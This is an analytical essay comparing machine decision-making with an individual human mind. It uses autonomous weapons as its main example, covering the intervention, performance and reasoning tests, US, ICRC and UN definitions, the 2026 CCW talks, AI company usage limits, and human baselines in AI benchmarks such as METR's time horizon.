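# Judging machine intelligence against an individual human mind: uses and costs, with autonomous weapons as the main example

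## Three ways to compare a machine with a person

Engineers, lawyers and the public often judge a machine that makes decisions by comparing it with a person. They ask whether a driverless car is as safe as a human driver, or whether a weapon picks its targets as carefully as a soldier. The person in such a comparison, real or imagined, is called the human comparator. These comparisons have guided research on artificial intelligence (AI) since it began. They also recur throughout the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. "Compared with a human" can refer to several different questions, and one drone flight is enough to show how they differ.

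In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden. It was a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area while it searches for a target. People had set the mission's limits beforehand, and someone pressed a button to start it. Onboard software then detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew the drone to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that a pilot with a working link stood by throughout but never used the link.

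That flight was a demonstration. The same flight could take place over a road near a front line, where nobody has checked who is in the vehicle or what it is doing there.

The intervention test is whether a human acted between the weapon's activation and its use of force. Here, no one did. People had described the sort of target they wanted, but nobody approved this particular vehicle. The pilot's ability to step in doesn't count, though a defender of the weapon may think it should, because the test covers only what a person did and the pilot did nothing.

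A machine passes the performance test if its results are at least as good as a human's on the same task. Here, the question is whether a soldier with the same camera and the same three minutes would have chosen the right vehicle more often or hurt fewer bystanders. Answering it takes many trials, people doing the same job under the same conditions, and some agreement on which results count. Military interest in this comparison is old. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of such machines in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." He expected them to do a better job than humans.

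The reasoning test is whether the machine reaches its decision in the way a human would, or understands what a human would. A soldier looking at the engineering vehicle might notice that it is pulling a bus out of a ditch, or that the crew are waving a white cloth. A program that matches shapes against categories learned from pictures may classify the vehicle as armoured with high confidence and have no category for the cloth. A machine might in principle pass the second half of this test without the first, by reliably recognising a surrender through a process that no human uses.

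### An attack in Zaporizhzhia

A deadly counterpart to the Swedish flight took place on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In the *New York Times* report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes how Ukrainian officials and drone experts reconstructed the attack. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the drone selected its exact target on its own, most likely propane tanks, but it crashed into a wall on the way and exploded.

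The evidence that no pilot was flying the drone is that it had a camera but no antenna, and that neither it nor the handful of others in its group gave off radio signals. Investigators also say they could read the code on its minicomputer and see which objects the software had learned to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that did the killing, though reporters photographed the computers in two similar ones. The account is detailed, but it comes from one side of the war.

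Assuming the account is accurate, people chose the petrol station but not the tank, so the result of the intervention test depends on which of them counts as "the target". The performance test is even harder to apply. A human pilot might well have missed the wall and blown up propane tanks in a city. The human probably does better if the task is to hit what the operators wanted hit. If the task is to spare civilians, the worst choice was to target a petrol station, which people made before the software chose anything. On reasoning, Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Nothing in that description suggests that it could have told a station with customers from a military fuel dump.

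### How the answers come apart

A landmine does poorly on every test. Nobody acts between the time it is laid and the time it explodes, which may be decades later. A sentry would do better because a sentry can look before firing, whereas a mine explodes under children and soldiers alike. The mine also does no reasoning that could be compared with a person's.

The three tests give different results for a chess program. It easily passes on performance, because it beats every living grandmaster. It fails the other two, because nobody approves its moves after the game begins and it plays by working through enormous numbers of positions that a grandmaster would never consider. Hardly anyone minds these failures, because a bad move in chess injures nobody.

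With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, the reasoning is human, because a person picks the target and fires. Software may help the pilot steer or identify objects without changing that, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out. The results can still be bad, because the pilot sees the ground through a camera, perhaps at the end of a long shift, and may mistake a tripod for a rifle.

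So "a human would never have done that" can be any of three complaints about a weapon, and answering one does not answer the others. A manufacturer might prove that its drone kills fewer bystanders than infantry do, but that would not answer a critic who objects that no person decided on the deaths. An army might require an officer to press a button before every strike, and the strikes might still be no more accurate.

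How much a failure matters also depends on the job. TechRadar notes that Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar emitters whose positions were unknown at launch. It understands nothing about radar crews, but few civilians own anything that transmits like an air-defence radar, so a crude match between signal and target is often good enough. An equally crude match for "a man carrying something" could pick out many civilians. A machine that scores badly against a human mind can still be dangerous. *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* (Holm and Banerjee, 2024) gives the example of killer robots, which are not highly intelligent but could still threaten a society.

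### From the imitation game to human-level AI

The best-known comparison between a machine and a person comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he saw that relying on the ordinary meaning of the words would reduce the question to an opinion poll. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and must question them to decide which is the man. The answers are typewritten so that voices give nothing away. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

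The imitation game is a performance test because it measures how often the interrogator guesses wrong and compares that with the error rate when only humans play. The task is to pass for somebody else in conversation, so a machine needs humanlike answers to do well, but how it produces them doesn't affect the score. Turing began with something close to the reasoning test and replaced it with a question that an experiment could answer. The game has no counterpart to the intervention test, because nothing happens to anyone if the interrogator guesses wrong.

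Five years later the ambition had become a research programme. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the aim of "human-level" intelligence at least as far back as the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference on AI, and finds that researchers have never agreed on what the phrase means. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed counting the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. All three are tests of performance, but on different tasks.

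Researchers also disagree about whether results are enough. *Levels of AGI*, a framework published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, defines progress by what a system can accomplish rather than how it does so, partly because researchers can measure accomplishments but have little insight into how many systems work. Other definitions require processes like those of a human mind, such as consciousness or abilities modelled on those of children. The dispute between the performance test and the reasoning test therefore extends beyond weapons to AI research itself. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that neither choice is neutral. Choosing economically valuable work as the task, for instance, implies that other work is worth less.

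Some writers would rather drop the human measure. Holm and Banerjee observe that a comparison requires saying which tasks matter, and that people rank themselves above other animals on tasks that people care about, though dogs are far better with smells. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought the question of whether a computer can think was "no more interesting" than whether a submarine can swim. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton says that a calculator is much "smarter" than people at arithmetic but much less capable at higher mathematics. An overall ranking of the calculator against a person would mean little. A comparison on a named task avoids this problem, which is one reason testers collect human baselines, the measured results of people doing the same task.

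### Why the comparator is usually one adult

Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human" within about a year and a half. People usually compare AI with a single person, as he did, and the comparison is useful because everyone has long experience of dealing with individuals. A reader who hears that a system writes like a good student, or recognises vehicles like a trained observer, knows roughly what to expect from it, which they would not learn from a score on an unfamiliar scale.

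A person usually does the job already, so it is natural to ask whether the machine does it as well. In war, for example, the machine takes over work that a gunner or pilot did. There are also many exams for individuals, and testers now give AI models legal exams and the SAT, an American university entrance test, as Axios reports. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the same habit in the design of AI benchmarks, most of which test a single model working alone, much as intelligence testing took the individual as its unit. But a gunner belongs to a crew and a chain of command, and some writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would compare machines with groups or even with all of humanity.

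The comparison also matters when assigning blame. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*), which a weapon does not have. *Warfare* suggests that the operator who switched the weapon on may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but concedes that this can seem unfair if the weapon did something the operator could not have predicted. Commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), though it is harder to reconstruct who decided what, and on what basis, after software has selected the target. A court needs a defendant, so it looks to the person who would have made the decision if the machine had not.

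### What the law asks of an attacker

The relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Comparisons between weapons and soldiers often involve three of its rules.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Applying the rule takes more than recognising the type of object. An army's armoured engineering vehicle is normally a military objective, but the same model is not one when a civil-defence crew is using it to clear rubble. Soldiers who have surrendered are no longer lawful targets, whatever vehicle they were driving.

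Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Both quantities are forecasts, so the outcome alone does not prove whether the attacker obeyed the rule. They also have no common unit, so someone has to judge, for example, whether destroying one vehicle is worth the likely deaths in the bus beside it.

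Precautions in attack are the practical steps that go with the other two rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall, because the bus may arrive after launch.

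Small Wars Journal interprets IHL as requiring human judgement on all three. *Warfare* instead says that an army could not lawfully use a machine unless the machine could understand the context and tell appropriate targets from inappropriate ones. A better machine might therefore meet the second requirement, but not the first.

### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe the human's place in an attack by a "loop" that runs from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself but a person can stop it. With the human off the loop (many writers prefer "out of the loop"), nobody can approve or stop an attack after the weapon is activated. A remotely piloted drone has a human in the loop. So does a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions to a person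 who makes the formal decision. A landmine has the human off the loop, as did the drone without an antenna in Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian account is right.

Usage of "on the loop" varies, which can mislead. *Warfare* gives as an example a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a human has selected. That rifle is much less autonomous than a weapon that chooses its own targets subject to a human veto. *Warfare* also considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. Although the commander can turn the gun off, *Warfare* does not count this as having a human on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself. It classes the gun with the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, two defensive systems that permit human control but react far faster than any human supervisor could.

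Another difficulty is that a machine can change category in mid-flight. The Swedish drone had a human on the loop while its link worked and a pilot was at the controls. If someone had jammed the link, the same drone with the same software would have been off the loop. Outlook India warns that the loop terms are not agreed legal categories, and that the real degree of control depends on design, deployment and whether an operator can intervene in time.

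Governments use the terms anyway. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine contrasts these with present systems, in which a human initiates the action. In the vocabulary above, the human would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", a statement that does not specify which decisions are critical. No treaty yet settles such questions for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*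 (2026).

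## Defining a weapon by whether a human intervenes

Regulating autonomous weapons requires deciding which weapons count. Most governments and campaigners now use the intervention test, under which a weapon's intelligence makes no difference. The most important versions of the test come from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a United Nations expert group that finished its text in September 2026.

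### Three official definitions

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. A weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and could override, an arrangement called having a human on the loop. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States said that its military had surveyed its own advanced weapons before writing the definition, and had meant it to describe systems such as Aegis and Phalanx, which it had used for decades. "Operator" means a person, as Sari (2026) notes in a working paper on target selection, so "without further intervention" means without further human intervention.

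The Directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if the operator chose the tank it is chasing, even though nobody steers it after launch.

The Directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although many people believe it does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review if the military need is urgent. The Directive does not cover mines.

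The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, defines autonomous weapons by autonomy in their "critical functions", meaning selecting and engaging targets. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) groups this definition with the American one as the "standard view", which many states, scholars and campaign groups share. The ICRC and the United States still disagree on policy. According to Anews, the ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The United States argues that existing law already covers such weapons, and that new bans could hold back weapons that would hurt fewer civilians than today's.

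The UN text, which concerns *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, such a system is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A weapon still counts if people have set the characteristics of its potential targets in advance, but there is an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people have determined themselves. This exception did not appear in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the previous December.

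Before the group adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them in the definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If a weapon can do these things, the purpose its designers built it for therefore does not matter.

### Five weapons, from activation to impact

The three definitions mostly agree when applied to five weapons, but some answers depend on how people use the weapon or how its software works.

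| Weapon | Last human act before impact | US Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | UN group (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | A soldier arms it | Fits the definition, but the Directive excludes mines | Autonomous | Doubtful, because it may not "identify" a target |
| Phalanx ship defence | The crew switches it to automatic | Autonomous, with supervision | Autonomous | Probably covered |
| Anti-radiation missile | The crew launches it | Autonomous if it chooses the radar, otherwise semi-autonomous | Autonomous if it chooses the radar | Covered if it chooses the radar |
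| Loitering munition that searches by itself | The crew launches it towards an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered |
| Drone with per-strike approval | An operator approves the strike | Not autonomous, if it cannot strike without approval | Not autonomous, on the same condition | Not covered, on the same condition |

After a soldier arms a landmine, the weight of whoever steps on it sets off the fuse. Lundgren and Wood count landmines as autonomous under the standard view, which is right if a weapon can "select" a target just by reacting to pressure. The UN wording also requires the weapon to identify its target, but a pressure fuse detects only weight. The chair's team restored "identify" for the 2026 sessions after it had dropped out of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A state that wanted to keep mines out of a new instrument could cite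 that word or the existing CCW protocol on mines.

Phalanx is a gun with its own radar. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, the radar detects an approaching object, a computer works out from its speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and the gun aims and fires. All this takes seconds, and the crew can stop it if they are quick enough. On the chair's reading, the words about loss of life cover any weapon capable of killing. They therefore cover Phalanx, which could hit a crewed aircraft, although its usual target is a missile with nobody aboard. Lundgren and Wood add that falling debris can kill people even when a weapon attacks only objects, so they doubt that the reference to loss of life narrows the definition much.

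An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radio waves that a radar gives off. If a crew detects a particular radar and launches the missile at it, the crew has chosen the target and the missile only has to reach it. If the crew instead launches the same missile towards a valley where radars may switch on, it attacks the first suitable radar it detects, which nobody chose. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles among the autonomous weapons that have existed for decades, but under the Directive's two categories, the missile's category depends on what the crew selected before launch.

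The crew of a searching loitering munition launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensors find something that matches the target description, and then it dives. The launch is the last human act, and it may come an hour before the explosion. Israel's Harpy works like this, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that its manufacturer calls it fully autonomous. The UN definition also covers it, because the chair explained that a weapon still counts if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack. Other loitering munitions send video to a pilot who picks the target, and those fall outside all three definitions if they can't attack in any other way.

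The drone with per-strike approval may still count as an autonomous weapon, even though it fires only after software marks a vehicle on a screen and an operator approves the strike. The American definition covers any weapon that "can" proceed alone, and the UN definition covers any that "is capable of" doing so. If a technician can turn off the approval step, the drone seems to qualify already, even in a war where operators approve every strike. A human can therefore intervene in an attack even though the weapon used is defined as autonomous. For example, the drone would still have been an autonomous weapon if the pilot in Sweden had taken it over and chosen the vehicle.

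### What the test gains

Officials can apply these definitions without deciding whether a machine thinks. The United States made this case in a 2017 working paper by comparing a weapon's software to a rocket engine. The law of war applies to how people use a rocket, regardless of whether its engine burns solid or liquid fuel. In the same way, it should matter that users rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, but not which algorithm it uses. To classify a weapon, an inspector needs to know what it does after activation and which steps require a person to act. The inspector can learn this from the design and from trials, but no comparable trial could settle whether a drone understands what it sees.

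It also means the definition should last. The United States opposes definitions built on technical criteria or on "levels" of autonomy, because new technology may make them obsolete. The present wording covers ship defences from the last century and a drone that runs on this year's image-recognition software. It does not require AI, as Anews points out. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the UN discussions once excluded existing weapons, which would have kept Phalanx and landmines off the agenda whatever they could do.

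The greatest benefit may be in assigning responsibility. IHL places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and the GGE agreed in 2019 that it places none on machines. An investigator who asks why a drone hit a bus therefore has to find the people whose decisions led to the strike. If an operator approved it, the investigator can start with what the operator saw. If nobody did, the investigator can question the commander who set the search area and the engineers who decided what the software would treat as a target. The United States observes that people can consider targeting during the development of autonomous weapons to an unusual extent. Months before anyone fires, a programmer can make some of the choices that a gunner used to make.

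This reading of the law conflicts with the claim in *Warfare* that a machine must itself be able to tell appropriate targets from inappropriate ones. The American view is that the law requires the people who use weapons, not the weapons themselves, to make legal determinations. A weapon that distinguishes poorly between targets and non-targets might then be lawful in an empty stretch of sea but unlawful in a port, because its legality depends on whether its user could reasonably rely on it there.

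### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

An attack has several stages, and a machine may carry out only some of them. The US military lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood argue that it matters a great deal which stages are automated. They worry much less about software that tracks a lorry after a soldier has identified it than about software that finds the lorry and leaves the tracking to a soldier. In the second case a person is still involved, but the software has selected what to look at. A definition that sorts weapons into autonomous and not autonomous doesn't capture this difference.

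The line was also hard to draw. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, diplomats at the GGE's final session argued over whether the exception should refer to a "specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". Bangladesh wanted the second wording because it would mean that a human had determined each target in the group, whereas the first might let a weapon select targets within a broader category. Panama and Colombia agreed and credited the ICRC with the suggestion. South Korea sided with the chair, who thought the extra precision was redundant.

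Ireland raised a different objection, that an exception for targets people had chosen could become a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed wording to address this, and several states supported the proposal.

Suppose an officer identifies a column of eight military lorries at a crossroads and launches a weapon at it. When the weapon arrives forty minutes later, two lorries have left and an ambulance has joined. The officer certainly chose the column, but it is much less clear that the officer chose the ambulance. The chair recorded an understanding that the exception covers a grouping that the attacking personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The exception would therefore cover "this tank platoon" but not "any tanks in the valley", though the understanding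 does not specify how long the officer's choice remains valid.

A second problem with the category is its breadth. Lundgren and Wood note that it includes landmines, missile interceptors and advanced AI weapons. They even suggest that it could include a chatbot that picks foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Most military lawyers would reject such a broad reading of "weapon" and "engage", but the other three examples are enough to show how broad the category is.

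Many delegations at the September 2025 session said that a working definition was enough for the group's purposes and that it should be broad, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A broad definition need not lead to a broad ban. Traffic law can classify both bicycles and lorries as vehicles but require a licence only for lorries. Similarly, campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons propose to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others.

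This definition causes problems when people judge one weapon in the category by the record of another. The United States says that states have used weapons that select and engage targets for decades without legal controversy. Its examples include Aegis, the Patriot air defence system and homing missiles that lock on after launch. This record is good evidence that IHL doesn't forbid autonomy in weapons as such, but weak evidence about a drone that searches a town for armed men, because an incoming missile over the sea is easy to recognise and has no civilian lookalikes.

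The definitions also do not measure how well anyone decided. The American submission concedes that an operator who approves strikes by reflexively pressing a button exercises little or no judgement, yet under these definitions that operator's drone is not autonomous.

### Could a soldier be an autonomous weapon?

Lundgren and Wood argue that the standard definition is so broad that it could count a human combatant as an autonomous weapon system. Military planners often treat an armed force as a "system of systems", whose strength comes from the way its aircraft, radios, vehicles and troops work together, so a soldier is one of the systems. Soldiers who have orders can also select and engage targets without anyone approving each shot, and nothing in the definition restricts it to machines. It could also cover a combat dog, or the bats that American researchers in the Second World War hoped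 to load with small incendiary bombs and release over Japan.

A fairly good reply in defense of the Directive is that an infantry soldier operates a rifle, so the rifle is the weapon system and the soldier is the operator who intervenes in every shot. The objection succeeds only if the commander is the operator and the soldier is the weapon, which is not how most people would read the text. Lundgren and Wood do not think armies should classify soldiers this way either, and use the example to show that the wording needs repair.

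I would give the comparison more weight than the classification, because a commander's relationship to a searching drone is similar to the one they have to a patrol.

A patrol and an autonomous weapon both act on general instructions, and the commander doesn't approve each shot in either case. Armies accept this from the patrol because its members can refuse an unlawful order, notice that somebody is surrendering, and stand trial for what they do. The intervention test establishes whether a person made the final choice, but the reasons for requiring a person need a separate argument.

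Lundgren and Wood begin their repair with a base definition, in which an autonomous weapon system is a "machine-based" weapon system that, provided it is working properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation "without contemporaneous human input". The term "machine-based" excludes soldiers, dogs and bats. The condition about working properly fixes a smaller flaw in the standard definition. A drone with a broken sensor can't select targets, so on a strict reading the standard definition would stop applying to it until someone fixed the sensor.

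Users then add modules to suit their purpose. One module covers how autonomous the weapon is and whether it can rewrite its own programming, and another lists the stages of an attack that it performs alone. Others cover whether its designers meant it to be lethal, whether it targets people or objects, whether it can move, and whether it operates in a swarm. An anti-personnel mine is then classified as an immobile weapon that targets people, and Harpy as a mobile weapon that finds and engages objects on its own. Negotiators could therefore restrict one of these weapons without restricting the other.

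The modules help to organise the disagreements but do less to settle them. The autonomy module leaves "level n" blank, so somebody has to supply a scale, and the United States rejects that sort of criterion. A treaty also needs a fixed boundary eventually, and each government will favour the modules that leave out its own weapons. Lundgren and Wood ask negotiators to be open about the political aims behind their preferred definitions, which would be difficult for a delegation.

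### The British threshold

The United Kingdom once used a much more demanding definition. Its Ministry of Defence wrote in 2017 that an autonomous system was one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, the ministry said that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

This is a version of the reasoning test, because it requires the machine to understand something that a human subordinate would. A junior officer ordered to keep a bridge open knows that the purpose is to let a convoy cross, and can change the plan if the convoy takes another road. None of the five weapons in the table could do that. A mine has no information about anyone's purposes, and Phalanx would fire at the same objects whatever the ship's captain was trying to achieve. Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx, so Britain could operate a weapon that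 fits the American definition and still truthfully say that, by its own definition, it had no autonomous weapons.

Lundgren and Wood believe that the definition was meant to produce this result. They infer the motive from the effect, but there is a more charitable explanation. Philosophers use "autonomy" for the capacity to make one's own choices, while engineers use it for working without supervision, and an official who started from the philosophers' sense could have written the British definition in good faith. Some other states also reserved the term for weapons "capable of human-level cognition", according to the Congressional Research Service. Whatever the motive, a humanlike threshold let a government renounce autonomous weapons while keeping all the weapons it had.

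The ministry replaced the document in 2022. The new doctrine is less strict, though still narrower than the standard view. It says that the United Kingdom has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop them.

A demanding threshold can also limit a definition to weapons that would be illegal. Lundgren and Wood make this criticism of a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal. They argue that no state could lawfully field such a weapon, because a system that reprogrammed itself could not pass the legal review that new weapons need. This criticism seems too strong. Taddeo and Blanchard say only that a weapon *may* also be able to change the rules by which it operates, and an ordinary guidance computer changes its internal state whenever it updates a target's position.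 But the general worry is sound, because a definition can prejudge the debate by covering only weapons that do not exist or would be illegal.

### The UN talks and their outcome in 2026

States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under a convention that works by consensus, so a single country can block a text that all the others support. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it should be legally binding.

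Much of the argument over the definition concerned the word "lethal". South Korea wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force or death. Panama replied that "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. As a compromise, the adopted definition mentions loss of life, but under another paragraph a weapon still meets the definition even if it can be used without killing anybody.

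The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. The chair more cautiously called the definition a "working characterization". Turkey accepted it on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

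Governments still disagreed about what to do with it at a preparatory meeting later that month, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and wanted negotiations on a protocol to start. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own methods of human control. The peace organisation WILPF reported that Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" in which delegates deleted whatever anyone disliked.

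The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol with binding prohibitions and controls. The conference instead gave the GGE a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. The instrument's legal status is undecided. According to Anews, the experts are expected to advise on it in 2028, and a binding protocol is one option.

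Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the previous month's resolution, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. According to Anews, the United States and Russia were reportedly among the powers that opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules.

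### Limits that AI companies set

AI companies set their own limits while states were still negotiating. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prohibited customers from using them for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. In early 2026 the US government pressed the company to revise those terms. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached an agreement with the US defence department that reportedly barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where human control was required.

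Neither limit matches the Directive. Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under the American definition even while its crew watches it, but a rule worded like Anthropic's would apparently permit a similar weapon because it operates under human oversight. The reported OpenAI term applies only where some other rule requires human control. The Directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States says it deliberately avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" in its policies. Unless another law or policy requires control, the OpenAI term may restrict very little.

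Both limits also allow decision-support systems. The US military continued to use Claude during its war with Iran in 2026. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not by itself stop a model from analysing intelligence or recommending targets, as long as a person formally made the decision to attack.

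## Human performance as a yardstick in AI testing

Unlike the intervention test, the performance test requires measurements of people. AI researchers have collected many human baselines, and road authorities have kept crash records for decades. In both fields, whether a machine counts as "as good as a human" depends heavily on which humans the testers chose and how they counted the results.

### Who sits the test

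*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes an ideal way to compare machines with people in general. Testers would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real work draws on knowledge that people usually get from growing up and formal education. These adults would receive the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the machine.

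Actual baselines are usually more improvised. For the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested 407 people from varied professions in a conference room. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that they paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The bonus matters because people on a flat fee have little reason to persist with a hard puzzle, and those who give up early make the machine look better. The video-game benchmark GameWorld has a much smaller baseline of two computer science students. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a system on those games, uses the novice of the two as its human reference.

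A human baseline for specialist work has to come from specialists. *TasteVal* (2026) tests whether AI systems can choose good experiments, and its baseline comes from 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The testers paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same computing budget and deadline as the AI system and the same AI model to write their code. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This rule isolates the researchers' own judgement, so the baseline does not show what they could do with AI help at every stage.

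Whether AI or humans score higher can depend on how much time they are given. *K-Bench* (2026) recounts that on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks from 2024, AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but fell behind at eight, because people gained more from the extra time. The appropriate limit depends on the use, since the two-hour result is more relevant to someone who needs a quick answer and the eight-hour result to someone planning a research project.

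Testers must then reduce many human results to one number. Suppose five people finish a game in 40, 50, 60, 90 and 200 moves, and a machine needs 55. The machine beats the median of 60 and the mean of 88, but loses to the two best players. TasteVal compares its AI systems with the best human attempt at each task, which is a much harder standard than the median that some other benchmarks use. A system that met either standard could accurately be said to beat humans.

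Failed attempts are hard to include in a human baseline. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how well models do without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 human attempts at problems, of which 495 succeeded. It used only the successes to work out how long each problem takes a person. This is reasonable for timing successful work, but the people who would have needed longest were probably more likely to fail.

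Readers can allow for these choices only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls on AI developers to state how many people took part in any human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. It found that the developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and that a few details appeared in none of the reports.

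### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure that relies on human baselines is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first hires people to attempt the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four,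 METR counts it as a two-hour task.

A model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a *b* of 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

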